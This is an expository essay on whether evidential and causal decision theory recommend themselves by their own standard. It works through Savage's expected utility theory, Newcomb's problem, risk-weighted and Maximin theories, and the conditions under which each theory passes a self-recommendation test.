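# Do causal and evidential decision theory recommend themselves? Expected utility theories judged by their own standard

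## Three versions of expected utility theory and an open question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what the outcome of her choice will be. It takes her aims as given and is concerned with which available act best serves them in light of her beliefs. According to expected utility theory, the standard answer, she should score each act by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and choose an act with the highest score.

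The three versions differ in the weights they use. The American statistician Leonard Savage published one version in 1954, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published another, now called evidential decision theory (EDT), in 1965. Causal decision theory (CDT) followed in the 1970s and early 1980s, when Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others responded to a puzzle that they thought Jeffrey's version got wrong. For most everyday choices, it makes no difference which version one uses.

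A decision theory is a general tool for choosing means to ends, and choosing a decision theory is itself a choice of means. So we can apply a theory to the question of which theory to use, and check whether it is among the best by its own standard. Savage's version of expected utility theory provably is. The question is harder for EDT and CDT, and the answer depends on exactly the details that differ from Savage's version.

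### States, acts and utilities

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, starts from states and consequences. A *state* is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the choice, and an *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, you are making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside it. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states, "good" and "rotten". The theory represents breaking the egg into the bowl only by its consequence in each state, which is a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Two acts with the same consequences in every state count as one act.

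The *utility* of an act in a state, written u(a, s), is a number that measures how much the agent values having done a in state s. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, so the scale is a matter of convention, as it is for temperature. Her *credence* in a state, written P(s), is her degree of belief that the state is the true one, expressed as a probability, and her credences in all the states sum to 1. A *decision problem* is the set of acts open to her on one occasion, together with the utility of each act in each state.

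Pettigrew (2023) gives a medical example in *On choosing how to choose*. A patient has one of two illnesses, and the doctor cannot tell which. Medicine 1 almost cures Illness 1 and does nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 cures Illness 2 completely but makes a patient with Illness 1 worse. The patient's present condition has utility 3.

| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
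| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

After listening to the doctor, the patient has credence 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2. The expected utilities are then:

EU(Medicine 1) = (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4

EU(Medicine 2) = (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6

So the patient should take Medicine 2, even though it can do harm and Medicine 1 can't. But the margin is thin, and Medicine 1 would be the better choice if the patient's credence in Illness 1 rose above 7/16, or about 0.44.

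In general, Savage's formula for the expected utility of an act a is:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The sign Σ is an instruction to work out the product for every state s and add up the results.

### What Savage assumes, and how it can fail

The weight P(s) in this formula does not depend on the act, so both lines of the medical calculation used the same 0.4 and 0.6. That was right, because swallowing a pill neither changes which illness the patient has nor gives the patient information about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes Savage's states as the features of the world over which the agent has no control. But the formula gives wrong results if the agent chooses her states badly.

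Take a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. She lets her two states be "I will pass" and "I will fail". The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these utilities:

| | Will pass | Will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying has the better number in each column, because studying wastes an evening whether she is going to pass or fail. Decision theorists say that not studying *dominates* studying. For any single credence p in passing, Savage's formula gives not studying an advantage of 6 − 2p, which is never less than 4.

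Something has clearly gone wrong, since studying helps people pass exams. The student's credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, so no single value of P(pass) is correct for both rows. This is *act-state dependence*, where the act causes, or is evidence about, the state its payoff depends on.

A defender of Savage can reply by describing the states differently. Savage does this himself. He says that if the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet, there are really four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. The student can likewise define the states by how her result depends on her studying. She has credence 0.2 that she would pass either way, 0.7 that she would pass only if she studied, and 0.1 that she would fail regardless. Studying doesn't change which of these is true. Savage's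 formula now gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she studies.

Savage hoped to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences among acts. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory points out, the repair requires the modeller to already know some of those beliefs, namely which states the agent takes to be independent of what she does.

"Independent" can mean two things here. A state is *causally* independent of an act if the act has no influence on it. It is *probabilistically* independent of the act if supposing that the agent performs the act doesn't change her credence in the state. The two usually go together, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is some evidence that the second will too, though the first toss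 doesn't influence the second. EDT and CDT disagree about which kind of independence matters.

### The evidential and the causal formula

EDT drops Savage's assumption by letting the weights vary with the act:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here V(a) is the evidential expected utility of act a, and P(s | a) is the agent's credence in state s given that she performs a. By definition, P(s | a) is P(s & a) divided by P(a), so P(a) must be greater than zero. Unlike Savage's theory, EDT therefore requires the agent to have credences about her own acts as well as about the world.

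For the student, who can go back to her original table, the calculation runs:

V(Study) = (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1

V(Don't study) = (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6

These are the same numbers that the redescribed states gave, but here no redescription was needed. Conveniently, EDT works with any list of states, provided that a state and an act together settle everything the agent cares about.

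CDT, in the form that Lewis gave it in 1981, goes the other way. It keeps weights that make no mention of the act and puts the causal structure into the states:

U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K)

U(a) is the causal expected utility of act a. Each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a complete account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. The student's three redescribed states ("would pass either way" and so on) are simple dependency hypotheses. P(K) is the agent's current credence in K, not conditional on her performing any particular act. u(a, K) is the utility of doing a if K is true. If K leaves something to chance, as when the act is to toss a coin, u(a, K) is an average over the possible outcomes.

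Lewis's formulation of causal decision theory is one of several. Stalnaker had proposed weighting each state s by the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do a, then s would obtain." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, the formulations give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

The causal formula has the same form as Savage's, with K in place of s. But Savage assumes that the choice of act gives the agent no evidence about the state. CDT applies even when her act is strong evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, and it ignores that evidence. When there is no such evidence, as with the two medicines, the formulas of Savage, Jeffrey and Lewis all give the same numbers. To make EDT and CDT disagree, we need a case in which an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to bring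 about.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised such a case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. She may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that she would take both. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all of this.

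| | $1,000,000 in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money. For EDT, the credence that the million is there is 0.99 given that she takes one box and 0.01 given that she takes both:

V(one box) = (0.99 × 1,000,000) + (0.01 × 0) = 990,000

V(both boxes) = (0.01 × 1,001,000) + (0.99 × 1,000) = 11,000

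EDT therefore favours taking one box by a very large margin. It would still favour one box with a much less accurate predictor, because with these payoffs one box has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

For CDT there are two dependency hypotheses to consider. On one of them the million is in the box, and the agent will get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. On the other the box is empty, and she will get nothing or $1,000. Her act has no influence on which hypothesis is true, because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Call her credence that the million is there q. Then:

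U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = (q × 1,001,000) + ((1 − q) × 1,000) = (q × 1,000,000) + 1,000

Taking both boxes scores exactly 1,000 more than taking one whatever q is, so the predictor's accuracy can't affect the difference, even though it can affect q. If she starts out undecided, so that q is 0.5, taking one box scores 500,000 and taking both scores 501,000.

Philosophers have argued about who is right for more than half a century. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box got $1,000,000, nearly everyone who took both got $1,000, and the only aim in the story is to get as much money as possible. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box and who would advise taking both, whatever she saw there. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out their reply to the one-boxers with a comparison to air travel. People in business class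 are richer than people in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. Likewise, the successful one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum.

Both observations are correct, which is much of why the dispute has lasted. One is about how people who choose in a certain way tend to fare, and the other is about what a particular choice adds once the boxes are in place. The two sides disagree about which of these a theory of rational choice should track.

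A case like this doesn't need a reliable forecaster, which some might dismiss as science fiction. Two prisoners who think alike are enough. Suppose each prisoner goes free if she alone confesses and serves eight years if she alone stays silent. Both serve five years if both confess and one year if neither does. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so CDT favours it. But if a prisoner is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does, and each year counts as −1, the evidential expected utility is −2.4 for silence and −4 for confession, so EDT favours silence.

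Another standard case is the *smoking lesion*, in which a hidden condition (usually a brain lesion, sometimes a gene) causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10, and the agent's credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. EDT then assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, whereas under CDT smoking is exactly 1 better, because it cannot give her the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that a real smoker would feel the craving before she chose, that the craving would already have given her all the available evidence about the lesion, and that EDT would then permit her to smoke (the "tickle defence").

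### The question Pettigrew left open

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, some causal decision theorists concede to one-boxers that, before the prediction, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. But adopting a decision theory involves acquiring a disposition to choose in a certain way. If CDT can recommend becoming a one-boxer, it is no longer obvious that CDT recommends becoming someone who chooses by CDT.

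The formal framework allows us to ask whether a decision theory recommends itself. Savage already treated a whole policy, with a provision for every contingency, as a single act. An agent who doesn't yet know which decision problem she will face can therefore treat each way of choosing as an act and score it by the utility of the option it would have her pick. A theory is *self-recommending*, roughly, if choosing in line with it is among the best ways of choosing by the theory's own scoring. Brian Skyrms (1982) and Christopher Meacham (2010) had already raised this question, as Kollin notes in an online comment.

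Pettigrew proved in his 2023 draft that expected utility theory is self-recommending, but noted that the reasoning holds only for Savage's version, where the states are independent of the acts. He left "for future work" the question of whether the causal and evidential versions also recommend themselves. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) keep the same restriction in *Choosing How to Choose*. It excludes Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there responds to how the agent chooses, and adopting a theory would settle how she chooses.

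## The test, and why Savage's version passes it

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), ten years before his paper on causal decision theory, Lewis tested inductive methods, which are rules for predicting unobserved cases from observed ones, by their own standard. One can use such a rule to estimate how accurate various rules will be, including itself. Lewis called a rule *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate.

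Lewis thought this was a weak recommendation. "Immodesty is too easy to come by," he wrote. He also showed that, under certain assumptions, exactly one rule in a family devised by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap is immodest. Sometimes it is the rule that assumes the frequency observed so far will continue. Someone who follows that rule and draws one red ball from an urn becomes certain that the next ball will be red.

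A lack of immodesty is more serious. If you trust a rule that rates a rival as more accurate, you should act on that rating and switch to the rival. Lewis compared this to an issue of *Consumer Bulletin* that rates its competitor *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable. He added that "you could not possibly trust Consumer Bulletin completely thereafter". A few years later, in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, he described immodesty as "a condition of stable trust".

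Skyrms brought the question to decision theory in 1982. Someone who expects a series of decision problems must choose a method for dealing with them, and that choice is itself a decision problem. Skyrms called the series a "world" and the choice of a method for it the "world decision problem". He noted that a rule might recommend itself for some worlds and recommend a conflicting rule for others.

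Meacham (2010) turned this into a definition in *Binding and Its Consequences*. The definition compares all the ways of assigning one available act to each decision problem, given an agent's credences and utilities. Some of these assignments describe how a follower of the rule would choose. The rule is self-recommending, relative to those credences and utilities, if all of those assignments get the highest score when the rule is applied to the assignments themselves.

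Pettigrew seems to have come to the idea independently. In *Self-recommending decision theories*, a blog post of July 2022, he wrote that the idea was so natural that someone must already have had it, and he asked readers for a reference. The nearest work he knew of, by Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow, assumed a decision theory that allows for attitudes to risk and used it to score an agent's credences. Pettigrew instead kept the credences fixed and scored the decision theories. He traces this approach to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information. The fullest treatment is the article by Pettigrew and colleagues, which *Theory and Decision* published online in October 2025.

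### Scoring a way of choosing

The agent in this test doesn't yet know which decision problem she will face, but she has a credence in each possibility. Her options are *picking strategies*, each of which selects one act from every problem she might face. Pettigrew and colleagues compare her to someone who leaves instructions for a stockbroker, or who nominates a proxy whose choices she can foresee. The utility of a strategy, in a given problem and a given state of the world, is the utility in that state of the act it picks in that problem. Only this utility counts, so a theory isn't penalized for being laborious to apply.

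The patient from the medical example can serve as an illustration. With her credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the two illnesses, Medicine 1 scores 5.4, Medicine 2 scores 6, and going without medicine scores 3. Suppose a friend will go to the pharmacy for her tomorrow, and she has to write the instructions today. She has credence 0.7 that the pharmacy will have both medicines, and 0.3 that it will have only Medicine 1. The pharmacy's stock has nothing to do with her illness. She has four strategies to choose from:

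| If the pharmacy has both | If it has only Medicine 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 2 | Medicine 1 | 5.82 |
| Medicine 1 | Medicine 1 | 5.40 |
| Medicine 2 | Nothing | 5.10 |
| Medicine 1 | Nothing | 4.68 |

Each score is an average over four possibilities, one for each combination of stock and illness. For the strategy in the top row, the calculation is:

(0.28 × 0) + (0.42 × 10) + (0.12 × 9) + (0.18 × 3) = 5.82

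The top row is also what Savage's theory would have her choose at the counter in each case, so here the theory recommends its own way of choosing.

When a theory permits several acts, several picking strategies can be consistent with it, and it may permit only some of them. In the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) calls a theory strongly self-recommending if it permits all these strategies, weakly self-undermining if it rules out some, and strongly self-undermining if it rules out all. He explains these grades in terms of delegation. If your theory is strongly self-recommending, you would be happy to let anyone else who uses it, and who shares your credences and attitudes, choose for you. If it is strongly self-undermining, you would not be happy to let any such person choose for you. Below, "self-undermining" without a qualifier means strongly self-undermining.

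Theories for people who decline to put a single number on their uncertainty tend to fall in between. In a version of an example from Pettigrew and colleagues, an agent takes two credences in a proposition X seriously, 0.6 and 0.4, and permits herself any act that is best on at least one of them. (This rule is called *E-Admissibility*.) She will face one of two problems, each with probability 1/2. In one she chooses between £10 for sure and £20 if X is false, and in the other between £10 for sure and £20 if X is true. Each of these acts is best on one of her credences, so her theory permits her to take the sure £10 in both problems. But that strategy has an expected value of £10 on either credence. On credence 0.6, she does better to bet on X when she can and otherwise take the sure £10, which has an expected value of £11. On credence 0.4, she does better by the same amount to bet against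 X when she can and otherwise take the sure £10. Because the cautious strategy isn't best on either credence, her theory rules it out when she chooses between strategies. It still permits the two better strategies, and each of them uses only acts that the theory also permits, so the theory isn't self-undermining in the strong sense.

### Failures that don't count

Meacham sets aside three kinds of case in which an agent can have good reason to prefer another strategy even if nothing is wrong with her theory.

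In the first, she expects her future beliefs to be worse than her present ones. Suppose she knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will have forgotten this by the time someone offers her a choice between a bet that pays £2 if it landed heads and one that pays £3 if it landed tails. She will then have credence 0.5 in each outcome, so expected utility theory will recommend the bet on tails, and she will get nothing. Given what she knows now, always betting on heads is a better strategy. The problem comes from her memory and would affect any theory that takes beliefs as input.

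She may also expect her values to change. Meacham's example is someone who now cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but believes that she will one day care only about money. She would rather her later self kept promoting happiness, but if her later self applies the same decision theory to her new values, she will pursue money instead.

Finally, she may doubt she will stick to the rule. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects she would drink if she went. Her theory recommends staying at home. But the strategy "go to the bar and don't drink" scores higher than staying at home, because it is scored on the assumption that she will carry it out.

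So Meacham restricts the test to agents who believe that they will update their credences by *conditionalization*, will keep their present utilities, and have only a negligible chance of departing from the rule. (To conditionalize on something you learn is to adopt the credences you previously had on the supposition that it was true.) I assumed these conditions in the pharmacy example without stating them, since I used the same credences and utilities to choose the medicine in each problem and to score the strategies, and the friend followed the instructions.

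### Best in each problem, so best on average

The proof that Savage's theory always recommends itself is short. Write f for a picking strategy, f(d) for the act it picks in decision problem d, and Q(d) for the agent's credence that she will face d. If the problem she faces is independent of the state of the world, her credence in facing d in state s is Q(d) × P(s), and the expected utility of the strategy is:

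EU(f) = Σ Σ Q(d) × P(s) × u(f(d), s)

The two sums run over all the problems and all the states. Now collect the terms that belong to the same problem. They all contain the factor Q(d), and what remains when you take it out is the ordinary expected utility of the act f(d). So:

EU(f) = Σ Q(d) × EU(f(d))

A strategy's score is the average of its picks' scores, weighted by how likely the agent is to need each pick. For the patient's best strategy, this gives (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 5.4) = 5.82, as before.

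In each problem, Savage's theory picks an act whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other available act. This inequality still holds after multiplying by Q(d), which is never negative, and adding up over the problems. So no strategy can score higher than following Savage's theory throughout. Pettigrew and colleagues prove this for any credences about which problem the agent will face, including credences spread over infinitely many problems, provided that there are finitely many states and that utilities have upper and lower limits.

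They add in Proposition 2.5 that a strategy scores strictly less if it has any positive probability of picking an act that falls short of the maximum. A strategy can therefore depart from the theory without scoring less only in problems that the agent is certain she won't face.

On this theory, a delegate's credences therefore matter as well as the theory they follow. In an example from Pettigrew's handout, Verity has credence 1/3 that the tennis player Paolini will win a match. She will have the chance to buy a bet that pays £10 if Paolini wins, at a price she doesn't yet know. Suppose that every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely and that she values money linearly. She values the bet at about £3.33. A delegate who also maximises expected utility, but with credence 1/2, would buy at any price up to £5. There is a 1 in 6 chance that the price falls between £3.33 and £5, and in that range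 the delegate overpays by 83p on average. Verity therefore expects this delegate to cost her about 14p, and would prefer one who shares her credence as well as her theory.

So far the problem she faces has told the agent nothing about the world, but often it does. A bookmaker who offers a bet on Paolini for only £2 may know that she is injured. Proposition 2.7 of Pettigrew and colleagues covers such cases. The agent first updates on the fact that she faces problem d, and then maximises expected utility with the credences P(s | d). The score of a strategy becomes:

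EU(f) = Σ Q(d) × [Σ P(s | d) × u(f(d), s)]

The part in square brackets is the expected utility of the pick, calculated with the agent's updated credences, and the argument works as before. If an offer of £2 lowers Verity's credence in a win to 0.15, the bet is worth only £1.50 to her. By her theory, she should decline when the time comes, and the strategy she ranks best in advance also has her decline at that price. As in the simpler version, Q(d) and P(s | d) are the same whichever strategy she adopts.

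### How caution about risk leads to failure

The same reasoning can fail for other sensible theories, even if they pick the best act in every problem. An agent who is certain which problem she will face will find that her theory recommends itself, but when she is unsure, picking the best act in each problem may not be best overall.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*, for example, lets an agent give bad outcomes more weight than expected utility theory does. An act's score starts at its worst utility. Each step up to the next better outcome then adds the improvement in utility multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a *risk function* that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the score is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², the agent is cautious, and a 1/2 chance of an improvement adds only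 1/4 of that improvement to the score.

*Self-recommending decision theories* applies this to an agent with r(x) = x² who will face one of two problems, each with probability 1/2. There are two equally likely states, independent of which problem the agent faces.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, act A | 3 | 6 | 3.75 |
| First problem, act B | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
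| Second problem, act C | 4 | 19 | 7.75 |
| Second problem, act D | 7 | 9 | 7.5 |

For act A, the calculation is 3 + (1/4 × 3) = 3.75. The theory picks A in the first problem and C in the second.

Now score the strategies. The one that picks A and C has four equally likely outcomes, which in order are 3, 4, 6 and 19. The agent is sure of at least 3, and she has a 3/4 chance of at least 4, a 1/2 chance of at least 6 and a 1/4 chance of 19. Squaring the probabilities gives:

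A and C: 3 + (9/16 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 13) = 4.875

The opposite strategy has the outcomes 2, 7, 8 and 9:

B and D: 2 + (9/16 × 5) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/16 × 1) = 5.125

The theory therefore ranks B and D, the strategy that goes against its advice in both problems, above A and C, the strategy that follows it. The two mixed strategies, A and D (5.0625) and B and C (4.8125), also score lower than B and D.

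In Savage's proof, a strategy's score was the average of the scores of its picks. Here the average for A and C is (3.75 + 7.75)/2 = 5.75, but the strategy scores only 4.875. Much of the gap comes from the 19. When the agent faces the second problem, she has a 1/2 chance of getting the 19, which carries weight 1/4. Before she knows which problem she will face, the chance is 1/4 and the weight is 1/16, so halving the probability cuts the weight by three quarters.

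One pair of problems may be an unfair sample, so Pettigrew considered an agent who will choose between two acts, with two possible states, when every combination of utilities between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If her credence in the first state is 0.3 and her risk function is x², she does better, by her own standard, to use an exponent anywhere between about 1.2 and 2. She therefore prefers a delegate who is somewhat less cautious than she is, though not one who ignores risk altogether. Pettigrew and colleagues found similar failures for other credences and distributions, but they have no general theorem. For bets like Verity's, however, Pettigrew says that if every price is equally likely, every risk function except r(x) = x leads the agent to prefer a different risk function, a different credence, or both.

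### The link to Independence

These failures occur because risk-weighted theory, like many of its relatives, violates the *Independence axiom*. According to this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, as long as you get the same third option otherwise. Adopting a picking strategy amounts to choosing such a mixture. With some probability you will face the choice between the two options and get the one your strategy picks, and otherwise you will get the third. If your preference between the two options reverses when each is mixed with the third, you prefer a strategy that picks the option you like less.

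The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. No assignment of utilities to these sums gives the preferred option the higher expected utility in both choices.

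Pettigrew and colleagues show that a theory that endorses both Allais preferences will undermine itself. Consider a choice between Safe, which pays £1 million, and Risky, which pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the agent has credence 0.11 that she will face this choice. If she will receive £1 million when she doesn't face it, the strategy of picking Safe gives her £1 million for certain and the strategy of picking Risky gives her Allais's first gamble, so she prefers the Safe strategy. If she will instead receive nothing when she doesn't face it, the two strategies match Allais's second pair, and she prefers the Risky strategy.

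But when she faces the choice between Safe and Risky, the amount she would otherwise have received no longer matters. If her theory favours Risky, it conflicts with the strategy she prefers in the first set-up, and if it favours Safe, it conflicts with the one she prefers in the second. If she is exactly indifferent between the two options, adding £1 to every outcome of Risky should make her prefer it. But so small an addition is unlikely to change her preference for the strategy of picking Safe in the first set-up, so the conflict returns.

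The argument assumes that her theory depends only on the probabilities and utilities of outcomes, and so treats a strategy and a lottery alike if they offer the same prospects. Expected utility theory satisfies the same assumption because the score of a mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts. Savage's proof also relies on this property.

### Why passing is not enough

A theory that permits every available act passes the test, since it never rules out any strategy. Pettigrew and colleagues give this example themselves and conclude that the test can only eliminate theories. Whether failing the test is enough to eliminate a theory is disputed.

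A much more demanding theory also passes. *Maximin*, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed, ignores probabilities and picks the act whose worst outcome is best. Applied to strategies, it scores each one by the lowest utility it could yield in any problem and any state. Suppose some rival strategy scored higher than following Maximin. Then in the problem where following Maximin does worst, the rival's act would have a better worst outcome than the act Maximin picks. But Maximin always picks the act whose worst outcome is best, so no rival can score higher.

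Few people would want to live by Maximin. As *Self-recommending decision theories* points out, it demands that you take £1 for sure over a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of £10 trillion and a 1 per cent chance of 99p. Its success in the test is also less impressive than it looks, because if the agent might face a problem in which every act could yield the lowest possible utility, all strategies have the same worst outcome and Maximin permits them all. Still, Pettigrew shows that a stricter version, which also rejects any act if another is never worse and sometimes better, passes too.

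Maximin also violates Independence, but it escapes because it produces ties where other theories produce reversals. If you mix two acts with a third whose worst outcome is worse than anything in either, both mixtures have the same worst outcome, so Maximin ranks them equally. Pettigrew and colleagues turn ties into reversals by assuming that a small improvement to one side will break the tie. Maximin violates that assumption because an improvement makes no difference to its ranking unless it raises the worst outcome.

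A close relative of Maximin does fail. *Γ-Maximin* is meant for agents with a range of credences, and it picks the act with the highest minimum expected utility across that range. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In one problem, the agent chooses between a bet that pays £10 if the ball is red and a bet that pays £11 if it is black and £1 otherwise. Γ-Maximin picks the bet on red, because its expected value is £3.33 whatever the proportion, while the other bet's expected value could be as low as £1. In another problem, she chooses between a bet that pays £10 if the ball is not red and a bet that pays £1 if it is black and £11 otherwise. Γ-Maximin picks the bet against red, because its expected value is £6.67, while the other bet's could be as low as £4.33.

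Now suppose that she is equally likely to face either problem. Whichever colour comes up, her picks are worth £5 on average across the two problems, and the opposite picks are worth £6. Γ-Maximin therefore rules out the only strategy that follows its own recommendations. Her uncertainty about which problem she will face acts as a hedge against the unknown proportion of black balls, and Γ-Maximin takes the hedge into account because her credence about the problem is precise. Plain Maximin can't take it into account because it has no probabilities to average with.

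### How the test differs from a money pump

Philosophers more often look for flaws in a decision theory by constructing a *money pump*, a series of offers that leaves anyone who follows the theory worse off for certain. If you prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C, you will choose B over A, pay to exchange B for C, and then pay again to exchange C for A. You end up with A, which you could have chosen at the start without paying anything.

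Maximin can be exploited in this way, even though it recommends itself. Suppose you can have 1 unit of utility for sure, or 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. Following maximin, you take the sure thing. You are then offered a second choice, between 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it doesn't rain and 0 if it does, and you take the sure thing again. Your total is 2, but gambling both times would have given you 3 whatever the weather.

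This argument adds up the payoffs of choices made at different times, and its targets can object to that in two ways. They can deny, as some philosophers do, that a loss spread over several stages of a person's life is irrational if each stage chose well by its own standards. They can also reply that there may be no good whose value to the agent adds up in the way the argument needs. Pettigrew points out that neither reply works against the charge of self-undermining, because the agent in his test faces only one decision problem, though she doesn't know in advance which one.

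He also objects that money pumps test a theory on one carefully chosen series of decisions, when the theory may make up for its losses elsewhere. Suppose that Paolini is as likely to win her match as to lose it, and that you can take a bet that gains 2 if she wins and costs 1 if she loses. You will then get a second offer, which is equally likely to be the same bet again or the reverse bet, which gains 2 if she loses and costs 1 if she wins. An agent with the very cautious risk function r(x) = x³ declines all these bets, since each has a risk-weighted utility of −1 + (1/8 × 3) = −0.625.

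If the second offer turns out to be the reverse bet, she has missed a sure gain, because taking both bets would have given her 1 whoever won. But she couldn't have known at the first offer that this would happen. Her best alternative would have been to accept the first bet and then take the second only if it was the reverse one. By her own standard that plan scores about −0.14 and declining everything scores 0, so she still prefers her own way of choosing even though it makes her exploitable in one of the two series. Deciding whether poor results in some situations outweigh good results in others requires a way of weighing them, and Pettigrew argues that only the theory's own weights avoid begging the question against it.

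## What the proof needs when choices bear on the world

Savage's theory passes its own test because a strategy's score is a weighted average of the scores of the acts it picks, with the same weights for every strategy. If the weights depend on the choice of strategy, this argument fails. A strategy that picks the best act in every problem can then score lower than one that picks worse acts but makes good problems or good states more likely. A few lines of algebra show what must hold for the argument to extend to EDT and CDT.

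### The averaging argument for EDT

EDT scores a strategy f as it scores any other option, by conditioning on the agent's taking it:

V(f) = Σ Σ P(d & s | f) × u(f(d), s)

The notation is the same as in Savage's proof, and P(d & s | f) is the agent's credence that she will face d in state s, given that she adopts f. It equals P(d | f) × P(s | d & f), so we can collect the terms that belong to the same problem:

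V(f) = Σ P(d | f) × [Σ P(s | d & f) × u(f(d), s)]

Now compare how she will choose on the day. Once she knows that she faces d, EDT gives each available act a the score:

V_d(a) = Σ P(s | d & a) × u(a, s)

The part in square brackets is almost the score of f(d), except that it conditions on the whole strategy and V_d conditions only on the act. The weight in front of the brackets is P(d | f), which can differ between strategies, whereas Savage's proof had Q(d) throughout. Both discrepancies disappear if, for every strategy, problem and state:

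P(d | f) = Q(d)

P(s | d & f) = P(s | d & f(d))

According to the first equation, adopting a strategy is no evidence about which problem she will face. According to the second, once she knows the problem and her act, the rest of the strategy tells her nothing more about the state. (This only has to hold for features of the state that affect her payoff in that problem.) The score then becomes:

V(f) = Σ Q(d) × V_d(f(d))

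From here the argument is the same as Savage's, so no strategy can score higher than one that follows EDT throughout.

The second equation allows the act to be very strong evidence about the state. EDT can therefore recommend itself even when the agent might face Newcomb's problem, which Savage's proof has to exclude. Suppose she has credence 0.2 that she will face it, with a predictor who forecasts only her act in that problem, and credence 0.8 that someone will instead let her choose between $10 and $20. The strategy of taking one box in the first case and the $20 in the second scores (0.2 × 990,000) + (0.8 × 20) = 198,016. Taking both boxes instead lowers the score to 2,216, so EDT favours taking one box in advance, as it does when she faces the problem.

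### The averaging argument for CDT

CDT weighs dependency hypotheses, and the ones that matter on the day are about her act. Let K be such a hypothesis, and suppose that adopting a strategy influences neither which problem she faces nor which K is true. Then each combination of a problem and a K is already outside her control when she picks a strategy, and together with the strategy it settles her payoff. So these combinations can serve as the dependency hypotheses for the earlier choice:

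U(f) = Σ Σ P(d & K) × u(f(d), K) = Σ Q(d) × [Σ P(K | d) × u(f(d), K)]

The part in square brackets is the causal expected utility of f(d) for an agent who has learned that she faces d and nothing else that bears on K. If she chooses with those credences, a strategy's score is again the average of the scores of its picks, and CDT recommends itself.

Unlike the formula for EDT, this one never conditions on f, so CDT's score for the strategy leaves out any evidence the strategy provides about K, however strong.

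### Four conditions

Both arguments also assumed that her payoff is u(f(d), s) or u(f(d), K), so it doesn't depend on what the strategy would have picked in other problems. For both EDT and CDT, the strategy's score must also be calculated with the credences she uses when she decides. That makes four conditions, two of which differ between the theories.

| Condition | For EDT | For CDT |
|---|---|---|
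| Problem | Adopting a strategy is no evidence about which problem she will face | Adopting a strategy has no influence on which problem she will face |
| State | It is no evidence about the state beyond the evidence that the act it picks provides | It has no influence on the state beyond the influence of the act it picks |
| Payoff | Her payoff depends only on what the strategy picks in the problem she faces | The same |
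| Credence | She chooses with her present credences, updated only on which problem she faces | The same |

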